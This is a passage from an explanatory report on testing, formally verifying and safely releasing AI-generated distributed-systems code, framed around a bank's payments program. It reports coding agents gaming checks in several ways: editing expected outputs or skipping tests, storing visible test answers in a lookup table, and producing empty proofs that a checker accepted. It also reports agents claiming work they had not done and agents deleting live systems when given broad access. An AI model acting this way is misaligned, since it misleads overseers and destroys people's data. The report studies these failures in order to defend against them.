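According to Lim, Antithesis found bugs in every Raft library it had tested by July 2026, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft. Lim's post advertises Antithesis's product, so its general claims about testing deserve some caution. The HashiCorp findings are easier to trust because Antithesis published the test and a detailed bug report that others can check.

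The test ran on three servers, and Lim thinks a junior engineer could write it in an afternoon. A client sends random bytes as commands. Each server counts the commands it has executed and keeps a *hash*, a short fingerprint of those commands and their order. After the same number of commands, all three hashes must match. In one run, the servers agreed for 243 commands, and then one of them executed a different 244th. Network trouble alone caused this, and no server had crashed.

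HashiCorp Raft is a mature library, used in infrastructure products such as Consul and Vault. It does nearly all its work in one main thread, but a separate network thread handles heartbeats, probably so that a busy server doesn't miss one and start a needless election. A heartbeat can also carry a new term, and then the network thread changes the server's term while the main thread is in the middle of something else. With servers A, B and C, the damage happens like this:

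1. The link between A and B is down. A stands for election in term 7 and C votes for A, but the reply is slow.
2. B also stands, fails in term 7, tries again in term 8, and wins with C's vote.
3. C's old vote reaches A, which becomes the leader of term 7. This is harmless so far, because C refuses anything marked with term 7.
4. A client sends A payment X. A's main thread checks that A is the leader and prepares to write X to the log.
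5. A heartbeat from B gets through. A's network thread immediately sets the term to 8 and makes A a follower.
6. The main thread, which has already made its check, marks X with the current term, now 8, and sends it out.
7. B, the real leader of term 8, puts payment Y at the same position in the log, also marked with term 8.

Raft treats two entries with the same position and term as identical, because a term should have only one leader. The servers therefore can't detect the conflict, and some execute X while others execute Y. In both this failure and the double withdrawal, a program checks something that changes before the program acts on it.

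The same race can make a server lose the record of its vote. In one published log, two servers won the election for term 286 about three milliseconds apart because the third had voted for both.

Two more bugs stopped the service without corrupting it. In one, an abandoned handover of leadership left a flag set on the old leader. If that server was elected again, perhaps much later, it refused every request until someone restarted it. In the other, a follower that had received a fresh copy of the data kept its outdated log and therefore rejected the next entries, so it was sent another copy, and the cycle repeated. Comparing fingerprints during the faults would not reveal either bug. Antithesis switched the faults off and then checked that the cluster recovered, which is a practical way to test a liveness property.

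Checking Raft's TLA+ specification could not have found any of the three bugs. The specification does not cover handovers or copies of the data, and it treats each step of a server as indivisible, although the heartbeat thread's steps are not. It is unclear how often the heartbeat race occurs in ordinary use, since it requires a network fault and two events very close together.

### AI models as authors and testers of protocols

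If experts leave such faults in a library that thousands of people use, a model's first attempt at the same protocol is unlikely to be free of them. Das and Coyne (2026), in *Testing LLM-Generated Distributed Protocol Code*, had models write three protocols and ran the code in a simulator that lost, delayed and duplicated messages. The two simpler ones were *two-phase commit*, in which a coordinator checks that several databases can all make a change before telling them to make it, and *ring election*, in which servers pass messages around a circle to choose a leader. The models did well on these but struggled with complex consensus protocols such as Raft, and they debugged inconsistently. A model's size alone did not predict how well it did.

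Newer agents do better, at least with help. Burgelin and colleagues gave their agent a ready-made framework to build on, then tested its code by killing replicas until only a bare majority was left. Passing required throughput to return to 90% of its earlier level and stay there. The version they adopted passed all 27 recovery cases. They also tried SkySynth, which builds software by writing tests and repairing whatever fails, but stopped it after eleven and a half hours on its first protocol, when some client requests were still not completing.

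Models can also look for bugs in other people's protocols. *Agora* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents. One keeps track of what has been tried, another invents scenarios such as a server that crashes after voting, and the third writes and runs a test for each scenario. The agents were tested on four codebases with four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for three hours each. They found 15 previously unknown bugs in the protocols' logic, at about $40 per bug with Gemini. Given the same time, single agents with tools for reading code found 22 simpler programming errors but no bugs in protocol logic.

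Thirteen of the 15 bugs were in research code. The two codebases in production use, etcd's Raft and the Sui blockchain, had one each, so the result is stronger evidence about lightly used code, which includes newly generated code. Of 46 bug reports, 12 were wrong, and keeping that share low was most of the challenge. When Liu and colleagues removed the component that explained which faults each protocol is meant to tolerate, the agents filed 107 reports against the crash-tolerant systems, and none was a real bug. A protocol designed only for crashes will fail if servers can send false messages, so such a failure is not a bug.

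These models are about a year old. Specula found 62 bugs with a newer model and a model checker, which suggests that agents have since become better at finding bugs. A bank can use such agents on its own program, provided that a failing test backs up every report.

### When the coding agent can see the tests

A coding agent usually works until the tests pass. If it can edit the tests, it can make them pass without correcting the code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that, instead of solving the task, some agents changed the expected outputs, skipped tests or altered the program that runs them, while others wrote code that works only for the visible examples. In the bank's case, an agent could change 0.37 to 0.38 in the file of recorded COBOL outputs, and the comparison would then find no difference.

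*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured how often models cheat on coding tasks by giving them tests that contradict the specification. For example, the specification might set a fee of 0.37 while the test checks for 0.38. A model that follows the specification fails, so any pass counts as cheating. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. It tested agents on 30 large tasks, from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. They passed nearly all the visible tests but many fewer of the hidden ones, and the gap was *smaller* for stronger models.

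The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Most of the gap in SpecBench came from programs whose parts didn't fit together, and deliberate cheating was rare. One database handled joining, grouping and filtering as separate features. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined those features in the same query. Stronger models build better programs, so their gap is smaller. In ImpossibleBench, models can pass only by cheating, and greater ability doesn't make them more honest. It is therefore a stretch for Zhao and colleagues to call the whole SpecBench gap "reward hacking".

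One agent cheated blatantly when asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and looked up the answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure dropped it because the table scored higher on the visible tests. An agent with access to the old COBOL program could cheat in much the same way.

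Among the runs with the largest gaps, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in task size, although individual tasks varied widely. Adding more visible tests helped only sometimes. Tests of combined features cut the gap for one database from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler.

In the case most relevant to a bank, which involved no cheating, Claude wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, all of them valid. It scored 83.3% on the hidden tests, and almost all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs. Similarly, a payments program developed against tests in which the network always works is likely to mishandle network failures.

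The obvious remedy is to hide some tests from the coding agent. Someone else should write them from the business rules and the list of assumed faults, and they should run on a machine that the agent can't reach. They should combine features, for example a standing order that falls due when the daily limit is used up and the database has just changed leaders. New seeds and new live traffic are useful too, since the code can't look up payments that hadn't been made when it was written. Once the bank tells the agent why its code failed a hidden test, the agent can write code to pass that particular test, so the bank also needs a last set that it uses only for the final decision.

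Hidden tests don't help when they share a flaw with the visible ones. The agent built by Burgelin and colleagues learned to send each request twice, over two connections to the same server. Their simulated network gave each connection its own random delay, so the first copy to arrive was faster on average than a single request, whereas in a real network both copies would normally share one route. The trick would also have scored well on hidden tests that used the same simulator. The researchers found it by reading what the agent had written, and removed it.

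## Machine-checked proof of generated distributed code

A *machine-checked proof* covers every order of message arrivals and server crashes that its model of the system allows, whereas even good hidden tests cover only some. A person or, often now, an AI model writes a step-by-step argument that the code meets its specification, and a program called a *proof checker* confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones.

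The withdrawal example shows how a short argument can cover infinitely many runs. Its invariant is that the balance and the money paid out add up to 100. This is true at the start, when the balance is 100 and nothing has been paid out. The corrected design reads the balance and decides in a single action. An approved withdrawal moves 80 from the balance to the money paid out, and a refusal changes neither, so the sum stays at 100 after every step. The proof therefore holds for any number of requests in any order, while the check with the TLC model checker covered only two requests.

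In the faulty design, the new balance is the amount seen earlier minus 80, so the sum after an approval is

(seen − 80) + (paid + 80) = seen + paid

This is 100 only if the amount seen is still the current balance. The design doesn't guarantee that, so the proof fails at the step that contains the bug.

### Specification, implementation, proof and checker

*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) uses a counter that can only go up to explain the parts of a verified program. The specification requires a new counter to read 0 and each increment to raise the reading by one. The program may store the count in any form. The version below, adapted from the paper's and written for the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq), stores it as a list whose length is the count.

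```
Definition state := list unit.
Definition start : state := nil.
Definition inc (s : state) : state := cons tt s.
Definition read (s : state) : nat := length s.
```

Theorem starts_at_zero : read start = 0.
Proof. reflexivity. Qed.

Theorem counts_up : forall s, read (inc s) = S (read s).
Proof. intros s. reflexivity. Qed.
```

The four definitions are the implementation, and the two theorems restate the specification (`S` means "one more than"). The proofs are between `Proof` and `Qed`. With `reflexivity`, Rocq computes both sides and checks that they are the same. If `inc` returned the list unchanged, Rocq would reject the second proof, because no list is one longer than itself.

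Rocq also accepts unfinished proofs if the author marks each one `Admitted`. An agent can therefore find out early whether a design is workable, but an accepted file may still contain gaps.

A replicated counter takes much more work to prove correct. To guarantee read-your-writes, each replica has to record how many increments it has received from each client. A client sends its own count with each read, and a replica that has received fewer of that client's increments must wait until it catches up before answering. The proof has to cover every message that could arrive at every moment, which takes dozens of intermediate theorems, called *lemmas*.

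### Writing the code and the proof together

Coding agents usually write the whole program first and try to prove it correct afterwards. In Inductive Deductive Synthesis (IDS), an agent extends the code and the proof together in small steps, and Rocq checks each step. In one small example, the agent had to write a function that decides whether every number in a list is below a limit. Its first attempt skipped any number that was too high, so a list containing only 5 would have passed a limit of 3. Rocq rejected the partial proof, and the agent corrected the function.

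When the work stalls, another agent suggests lemmas or, if that does not help, a new design. One of the hardest specifications came from Chapar, an earlier verified data store built by people. The first design for it kept all of a replica's data in one object, so the proof had to cover every key and every message at once. The next design gave each key its own entry, which split the proof into manageable cases.

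Agarwal and colleagues tested IDS on seven specifications of replicated key-value stores, which are simple databases that keep one value under each name. For comparison, they gave the same task and budget to two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The table shows how many of three runs ended with a complete proof and a working program.

| Guarantee | Codex | Claude Code | IDS | Time and cost with IDS |
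|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 hours, $52 |
| Monotonic writes: every replica applies a client's writes in order | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 hours, $58 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 hours, $93 |
| Monotonic reads: a client never sees older data than before | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 hours, $102 |
| Causal consistency: whoever sees a write also sees the writes that led to it | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 hours, $155 |
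| Causal consistency for chosen topics only | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 hours, $136 |
| Causal consistency as defined for Chapar | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 hours, $148 |

The general agents met two of the seven specifications and IDS met all seven, counting a specification as met if at least two runs succeeded. IDS took about 6.9 hours and $106 per specification on average. Chapar's original proof took experts 9 to 12 months. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so general agents would probably do better today.

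Two further tests suggest that the gain comes from developing code and proof together. When the agent had to finalize the implementation before starting the proof, read-your-writes was the only specification that succeeded in most runs. When Claude Code received the finished programs from IDS and only had to prove them correct, it succeeded for four of the seven. The details of Rocq's error messages mattered even more. When the agent saw only "accepted" or "rejected", no specification succeeded more than once in three runs.

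The programs are tiny by a bank's standards, at 76 to 126 lines each, with proofs of roughly 550 to 3,800 lines. In all five cases where the paper gives both lengths, the specification is longer than the program. A reviewer relying on such a proof therefore has more to read than if they reviewed the program itself, though the specification describes what the store should do, not how it does it. An expert needed a few days to help write the six new specifications.

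The seven specifications also leave out much of what a bank needs, including recovery after a fault and adding or removing servers. None of the guarantees would prevent the double withdrawal. Even under causal consistency, two replicas can each approve a withdrawal of 80 from an account holding 100 if neither has received the other's update.

### Proofs of nothing

In one run, an agent produced a store that refused every write, and Rocq accepted the proof. The theorem was that the program's clients never observe anything the specification forbids. This is a safety property, so a store that does nothing satisfies it.

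IDS therefore checks each finished proof with an *audit*, a fixed script that involves no AI model. The script checks for remaining gaps, added assumptions, changes to the specification and five patterns of empty solution, such as a store that refuses every write. With the audit, 20 of 21 runs ended in a genuine proof and the other ran out of budget. Without it, only 7 of 21 did, while 9 still contained gaps or unproved assumptions and 5 proved nothing of substance.

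Two thirds of the results without the audit were worthless, although Rocq had made no mistake. The script covers only the kinds of cheating that Agarwal and colleagues had observed. A store that refused writes to one key would match none of the five patterns, although the speed test that IDS runs on each finished program might expose it. A bank that receives a proof from an AI model should have its own audit and should also run the program to see whether it does anything useful.

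### Formal specification or plain description

An appendix to the paper examines whether a formal specification helps an agent that doesn't write a proof. For each of four guarantees, Codex wrote 100 programs and chose the best one itself, working from the formal specification in one setting and from a paragraph of plain English in the other. Agarwal and colleagues ran each chosen program through a scenario designed to break it, then used IDS to try to verify those that passed.

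| Guarantee | From the formal specification | From plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | Passed the scenario, proved | Passed the scenario, not proved |
| Monotonic writes | Passed the scenario, not proved | Passed the scenario, not proved |
| Monotonic reads | Failed the scenario | Failed the scenario |
| Causal consistency | Failed the scenario | Failed the scenario |

This is weak evidence for the value of a formal description, because the two settings differ in only one result. "Not proved" means only that IDS did not finish within its budget, so the program may still be correct. The failures in the lower rows are more informative. Codex could compile and test its programs and had 100 attempts at each guarantee, but the programs it chose for the two harder guarantees failed in a single scenario. It had used textbook techniques that did not fit these specifications, much as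 the models in SysMoBench reproduced textbook Raft.

### A consensus protocol designed by an AI agent

IDS searches for a program that meets a fixed specification. AI-greement, an agent that Burgelin and colleagues built in October 2026 and ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, also had to invent a consensus protocol, called A-greement. In A-greement, chosen replicas answer reads on their own under a lease, so a client often needs to contact only the nearest one. Writes to rarely used keys skip the leader, and writes to busy keys finish at a replica close to the readers.

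In emulated networks with 5 or 9 replicas, A-greement's average delay was 12.2% lower than that of the fastest existing protocol in the comparison when half the operations were writes, and 33.3% lower when 5% were writes. However, when half were writes, its 99th-percentile delay was 13.8% higher than that protocol's. The whole process took about 24 hours and cost about $199. Formalising and proving the final design used 91% of the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

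The proof, written for the proof checker Lean, shows that a model of A-greement is linearizable no matter how messages are delayed or which minority of replicas crashes. Linearizability is stronger than any of the seven guarantees above, but it would not prevent the double withdrawal by itself, because A-greement's store offers only reads and writes.

The proof covers safety but not liveness. In the trial described earlier, a general coding agent produced protocols that could stop serving clients even though a majority of replicas had survived, and a safety proof would not have ruled them out. The evidence that A-greement keeps serving clients after crashes comes from tests. In nine runs with five replicas, the team crashed one replica and then another 15 seconds later. Each time, throughput returned to at least 90% of its earlier level within about three seconds.

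### Flaws found by failed proofs

Burgelin and colleagues also had the agent formalise several published protocols to give it examples. When a proof failed, the agent looked for a sequence of events that broke the protocol. It found four flaws that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had reported before.

Two are in optimisations proposed for EPaxos, a protocol without a permanent leader. Each EPaxos replica records which conflicting commands a command depends on, and works out the order from that. The optimisations let a replica skip a dependency that appears to come later. Suppose an account holds 100, command X withdraws 80 and command Y withdraws 50:

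1. One replica commits X, then Y with a dependency on X. It approves X and refuses Y, leaving 20.
2. A second replica has learned of Y when a delayed, provisional message about X arrives. In that message, X appears to come after Y.
3. The second replica skips X, approves Y and later refuses X, leaving 50.

The other EPaxos flaw has the same effect, but occurs because skipping one command can hide another behind it. The remaining two flaws are in Bodega. One is the repeated write after a timeout, described earlier. The other lets a client read a new value from one replica and then the old value from the leader. One member of the team had already noticed the second flaw, but the agent found it without a hint.

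Human researchers had overlooked these design flaws, and a proof attempt exposed them without running any program. The agent copied one of Bodega's flaws into A-greement, and the researchers had to remove it.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The largest proof effort of the year concerned ordinary code written by people. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic contrasts this with the operating system kernel seL4, whose verification took 20 person-years.

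The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually feeds random data to open-source software to make it crash. Each library has small test programs for this purpose, which Claude turned into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test entry points. They show that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

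The total in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) works out to nearly 1.5 million lines per library. No one could review that much by hand, so confidence in the proofs has to rest on the checker and the much shorter theorems.

The project shows that models can now produce proofs about real software on an industrial scale. But the property is much simpler than a bank's requirements, since a program can charge 0.38 instead of 0.37 without crashing. The test programs are also *single-threaded* (they do one thing at a time), so the proofs don't address messages between servers or overlapping operations.

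### From "proved" to "dependable"

Suppose the bank has a proof for its payments program, and a manager concludes that the service is dependable. For that to follow, several other things have to be true:

- The specification covers what customers need.
- The proof is complete and the tools that checked it work.
- The program in service is the one that the proof is about.
- The network, the disks and the surrounding code behave as the proof assumes.
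- The service also answers, and soon enough.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined such premises in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They reviewed and tested three expert-built verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Most were in the unverified code that connects the proved core to the network and the disk, the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools, and none were in the proved protocols.

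The absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that proof works where it applies. Proof also helps where replication cannot. If the bank proves that the program never pays a request twice, this holds for all five copies, so no input can make them all pay twice. The other findings show how each premise can fail.

IronFleet's specification did not require that a repeated request take effect only once, so a version that executed it twice could still have had a valid proof. In a payments program, this would mean that a verified system could pay twice. The read-your-writes specification printed in the IDS appendix seems to have a gap too. Under that specification, a replica checks whether it has a client's latest writes only if the value it holds came from that client. Suppose Ben sets an account's balance to 100, and Ana then changes it to 20. A replica that has not yet received Ana's write still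 holds Ben's value, so it skips the check and may show Ana 100. If the Rocq file matches the printed definition, the proved store can return the outdated values that read-your-writes is meant to prevent.

Cryptography is well suited to machine-checked proof because published standards define the correct results, whereas a bank's fee rules rarely have such a standard. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how agents write the proofs for a library used in Windows, while people concentrate on reviewing the formal version of the standards and the main properties.

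The premise that the proofs are complete and the tools work failed in IronFleet when a prover crash caused the build system to report success. The IDS audit shows how often AI-written proofs can be incomplete or empty even when the checker works correctly. The bank can guard against both problems fairly easily by rerunning the checker on another machine and automatically searching the files for gaps.

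How closely a proof matches the running program varies widely. Anthropic's proofs are about compiled code, which is as close as software proofs usually get. IDS proves code written in Rocq and automatically translates it into OCaml, so users have to trust the translation and the OCaml compiler. A-greement's proof covers a model in Lean, but the tests ran a separate program of 8,300 lines of Go, and a human expert has to judge whether the two match. A proof of this kind would not reveal the heartbeat bug in HashiCorp's Raft library, because the protocol was correct but the library's threads did not follow it.

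Most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found violated an assumption about the verified code's environment. In Verdi, a crash while the system was saving a snapshot could lose data. In Chapar, a duplicated network packet could break the consistency that the proof had established. IDS tests its stores on an unverified network layer modelled on Chapar's. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes a more recent case, in which random data fed to a verified implementation of the compression library zlib exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the unverified support code beneath the verified program.

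Some deliberate assumptions don't suit a bank. A-greement's replicas keep accepted commands in memory, and the protocol assumes that a crashed replica never restarts. If a power cut stopped all the replicas, confirmed payments could be lost without contradicting the proof. To meet an RPO of zero, the bank would need a different protocol or a new proof that covers disks and restarts.

A proof of safety doesn't show that the service answers in time. Agarwal and colleagues used an expert-written reference program for monotonic writes as a speed baseline, but it never finished a test run within the 180-second limit. Reads became slower with each write because the program had to work back through all the earlier writes. Proofs of liveness exist, but they usually include no deadline and don't rule out overload like that of Microsoft's email gateways.

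The most promising target for proof in the payments program is the short `withdraw` function, including its record of earlier requests. It is about as small as the programs that IDS has handled, its rules are easy to state, and a mistake in it would affect every replica. The million lines around it, which print statements and calculate fees, are much less promising because someone would first have to write a specification for all of them.

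The bank can then use fault injection to test the proof's assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that concentrates on the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Similar tests at the bank would deliver every network packet twice, fill a disk, and cut the power during a snapshot, then check that every confirmed payment is still there after the restart.

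## Human review, staged release and rollback

Even with hidden tests and a proof of the `withdraw` function, people at the bank still have to decide whether the payments program may handle real money, how quickly to move customers onto it, and how to roll it back if it turns out to be wrong. They can start by reading the code.

### What a reviewer can see

Some faults are easier to find by reading the code than by testing it, such as a handler that ignores a lost database connection. A reviewer can also spot a call to the local clock, or a table of stored answers where there should be a calculation.

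Reading code seldom reveals performance and timing faults. Someone has to run the program under load to find out whether it will keep up with demand at noon on payday, or whether its threads will spend most of their time waiting for one lock.

Reviewers usually read a *diff*, a list of the lines that a change adds or removes, and the problem may lie outside it. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports an example from David Loker of the code-review firm CodeRabbit. An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but it relied on wrong assumptions about the underlying system and would have taken down the production database. The missing rollback in the translated payments program is similarly hard to catch, because the fault is an omission and the reviewer finds no incorrect line.

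Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a reviewer can't tell from a compact diff and passing tests whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour or whether the riskiest decisions are visible. In a large codebase, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so other tools have to record the evidence. An agent's claim to have finished is weak evidence that it solved the task. In one set of 1,750 runs across four models that Jarmak describes, one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

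### A review that people can finish

Suppose a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. The million lines of the translation would take about 3,300 hours, or two years of full-time reading, and the reviewer would stop paying attention long before the end. It makes more sense to begin with the design and the failure paths:

1. Where does each transaction begin and end, and which store holds the balances?
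2. At each call to another system, what happens if the call fails, takes too long, or succeeds but the answer gets lost?
3. Which values come from the clock, from random numbers or from another system, and could they differ between replicas?

If the program calls other systems from 400 places and each takes fifteen minutes to check, answering the second question takes 100 hours, which a small team can manage in a week. Line-by-line reading is then worth the time only where a mistake would do the most damage, such as in the `withdraw` function and the acceptance test.

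Each part of the program also needs a named owner who can explain it without asking the model and is responsible for it after the release. If nobody understands the code and repairs take four hours instead of two, the single payments server is down for 35 hours a year instead of 17.5.

A second AI model can read all million lines cheaply, but its approval is weak evidence that the code is correct. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from different models often fail on the same inputs, so a reading model may well overlook what the writing model overlooked. Its objections are more useful, but each one needs a failing test to back it up, as with the bug-hunting agents described earlier. The second model should preferably come from another company, and it should not see the first model's explanation of the code, because a plausible explanation can mislead a model as well as a person.

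### Defect rates and review load

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell something related to the problem. The first four rows below are from Nolan's article, and the last is from Stokel-Walker (2026), *AI code causes real world production outages*.

| Who ran it | What they examined | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit, code review, December 2025 | 470 open-source pull requests (proposed changes) | About 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code | Most issues never cause an outage |
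| METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, early 2026 | AI solutions that had passed a well-known coding test | Human reviewers would have rejected half | Models have improved since |
| Fastly, cloud services, July 2025 | A survey of developers | Nearly 30% of senior and 17% of junior developers said fixing AI output took up most of the time it saved | Opinions, not measured hours |
| Apiiro, security | Developers with and without AI tools | About ten times as many security issues with AI | Developers with AI may also produce more code |
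| Undo, debugging tools, July and August 2026 | A survey of 300 senior engineering leaders | 81% reported an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools | See below |

METR's result is the most relevant to review because people judged the code itself. It implies that passing tests can't replace human review, although the rejected code would not necessarily have failed in service. None of the five measured how often generated code causes an outage compared with code that people write, which is what a bank would most like to know.

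In its survey, Undo asked leaders at large American and British companies with mission-critical software whether, in the last six months, they had experienced a production incident or an outage linked to their use of AI coding tools. News coverage turned the result into the claim that four in five organisations had outages because of AI code, but an incident can be minor, and being linked to AI tools doesn't mean being caused by them. A large company also makes so many changes that it is likely to answer yes even if very few go wrong. If one AI-assisted change in 1,000 leads to an incident, a company that makes 1,660 such changes in six months has an 81% chance of at least one incident.

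The leaders in the survey also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their engineers fully understand it, and that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. These are managers' estimates, and Undo sells debugging tools, but the figures are consistent with what an Amazon engineer told Nolan: people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".

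### Amazon, March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the longest, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices for about six hours. At the time, Amazon attributed an outage with these symptoms to "a software code deployment", according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

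Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note for a meeting on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Roytburg reports that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

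NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of the documents, reports that an incident on 2 March, to which Amazon's AI assistant Q had contributed, led to about 120,000 lost orders. The outage of 5 March, which followed a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process, led to 6.3 million lost orders. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, announced 90 days of "controlled friction" for about 335 important systems, including a second reviewer for each change.

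Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake have a broader impact than they should have. Amazon also denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

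The two accounts conflict less than their headlines. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice makes an AI-assisted change, even if the tool wrote no code. The rule requiring two reviewers on 335 systems applies to everyone, not just engineers who use AI. But the Financial Times also reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, and Amazon told Fortune that no such requirement exists. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* repeats the sign-off requirement as fact.

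The quoted documents do not establish that AI-written code caused any of the outages. If NDTV's figures are right, by far the largest loss came from a change that had skipped the approval process. Skipping approval would have been dangerous whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

### Approvals and permissions

Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where a release can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops the release. The bank's release tool should install a version only if two approvals are recorded for exactly that version. The bank can test this by submitting a harmless change, rejecting it, and checking that it never reaches a server.

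One approver would own the code, and the other would have neither written it nor instructed the agent. The second approval adds less assurance than the first because the second approver tends to trust the first. Giving them different tasks helps. For example, one could check the failure paths and the other the business rules.

An agent with access to live systems can bypass all these safeguards. In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, was interrupted in one region after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. A senior employee quoted by The Stack said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. It denies the Financial Times' claim of a second such outage at AWS. Amazon has since made peer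 review mandatory for production access but, as The Stack notes, didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents.

Even by Amazon's account, the remedy is narrower permissions. Nolan reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev learned this after a more serious loss. He was updating a website with Claude Code when a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. It erased the live site and a database with years of course data, which Grigorev recovered only with help from AWS. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the original data and the recovery data, and notes that a warning in the prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities.

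For the payments program, the permissions could look like this:

| Action | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Read the source code and write changes on a separate copy | The agent |
| Run tests on isolated machines with invented data | The agent |
| Change tests, invariants or recorded COBOL outputs | The agent proposes, a person approves |
| Install a version on live servers | The release tool, after two approvals |
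| Change or delete live data | A person, with a second person's approval |
| Delete backups before they expire | Nobody |

These limits slow emergency repairs, even where an agent might find and fix the fault in minutes. The bank can relax them for one kind of action at a time, as Jarmak recommends, perhaps starting with restarts of a single server.

### The argument about hurried patches

The pressure to skip such checks grew in November 2026. Within a week, outages hit Microsoft's email, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and the classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report in The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that organisations had overwhelmed their systems by installing many security fixes at once. They said organisations were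 doing this because AI models were finding flaws faster than ever and attackers had similar models. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people.

Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier. *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,200 for November, almost 20 times the previous year's. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

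It is less certain whether patches caused particular outages. The best evidence concerns the banks. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed real-time AI security patching for recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). That explanation reflects better on the bank than carelessness would, but Moynihan was in a position to know. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages.

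In its statement, JPMorgan blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and did not mention a patch (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), from the little-known fact-checking site Crosscheck, treats official explanations like this one as contradicting the hurried-patching argument. JPMorgan's explanation does not contradict it, since a patch can introduce a bug. But hurried patching is a poor explanation for the air traffic outage, which followed the installation of a router, and for Microsoft's, since the update behind it had been running for more than three months.

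Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that there was no evidence of a link between the outages. They could still share a background cause, such as too many changes to old systems. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested something similar when he spoke of new technology pushed on top of "really old computer systems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). None of these accounts contains evidence that an AI model wrote a faulty patch.

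Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit a known flaw in the meantime. But figures Kitson cites suggest that many patches could wait a day. Of 100,000 vulnerabilities documented in 2026, attackers had exploited just over 1,300. Nobody knows in advance exactly which ones attackers will use, but a bank can immediately install patches for those most likely to be exploited and put the rest through the normal stages.

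### Staged release and the canary

In a *staged release*, the bank first sends a small share of the traffic, called a *canary*, to the new version. It increases the share only if the measurements stay good.

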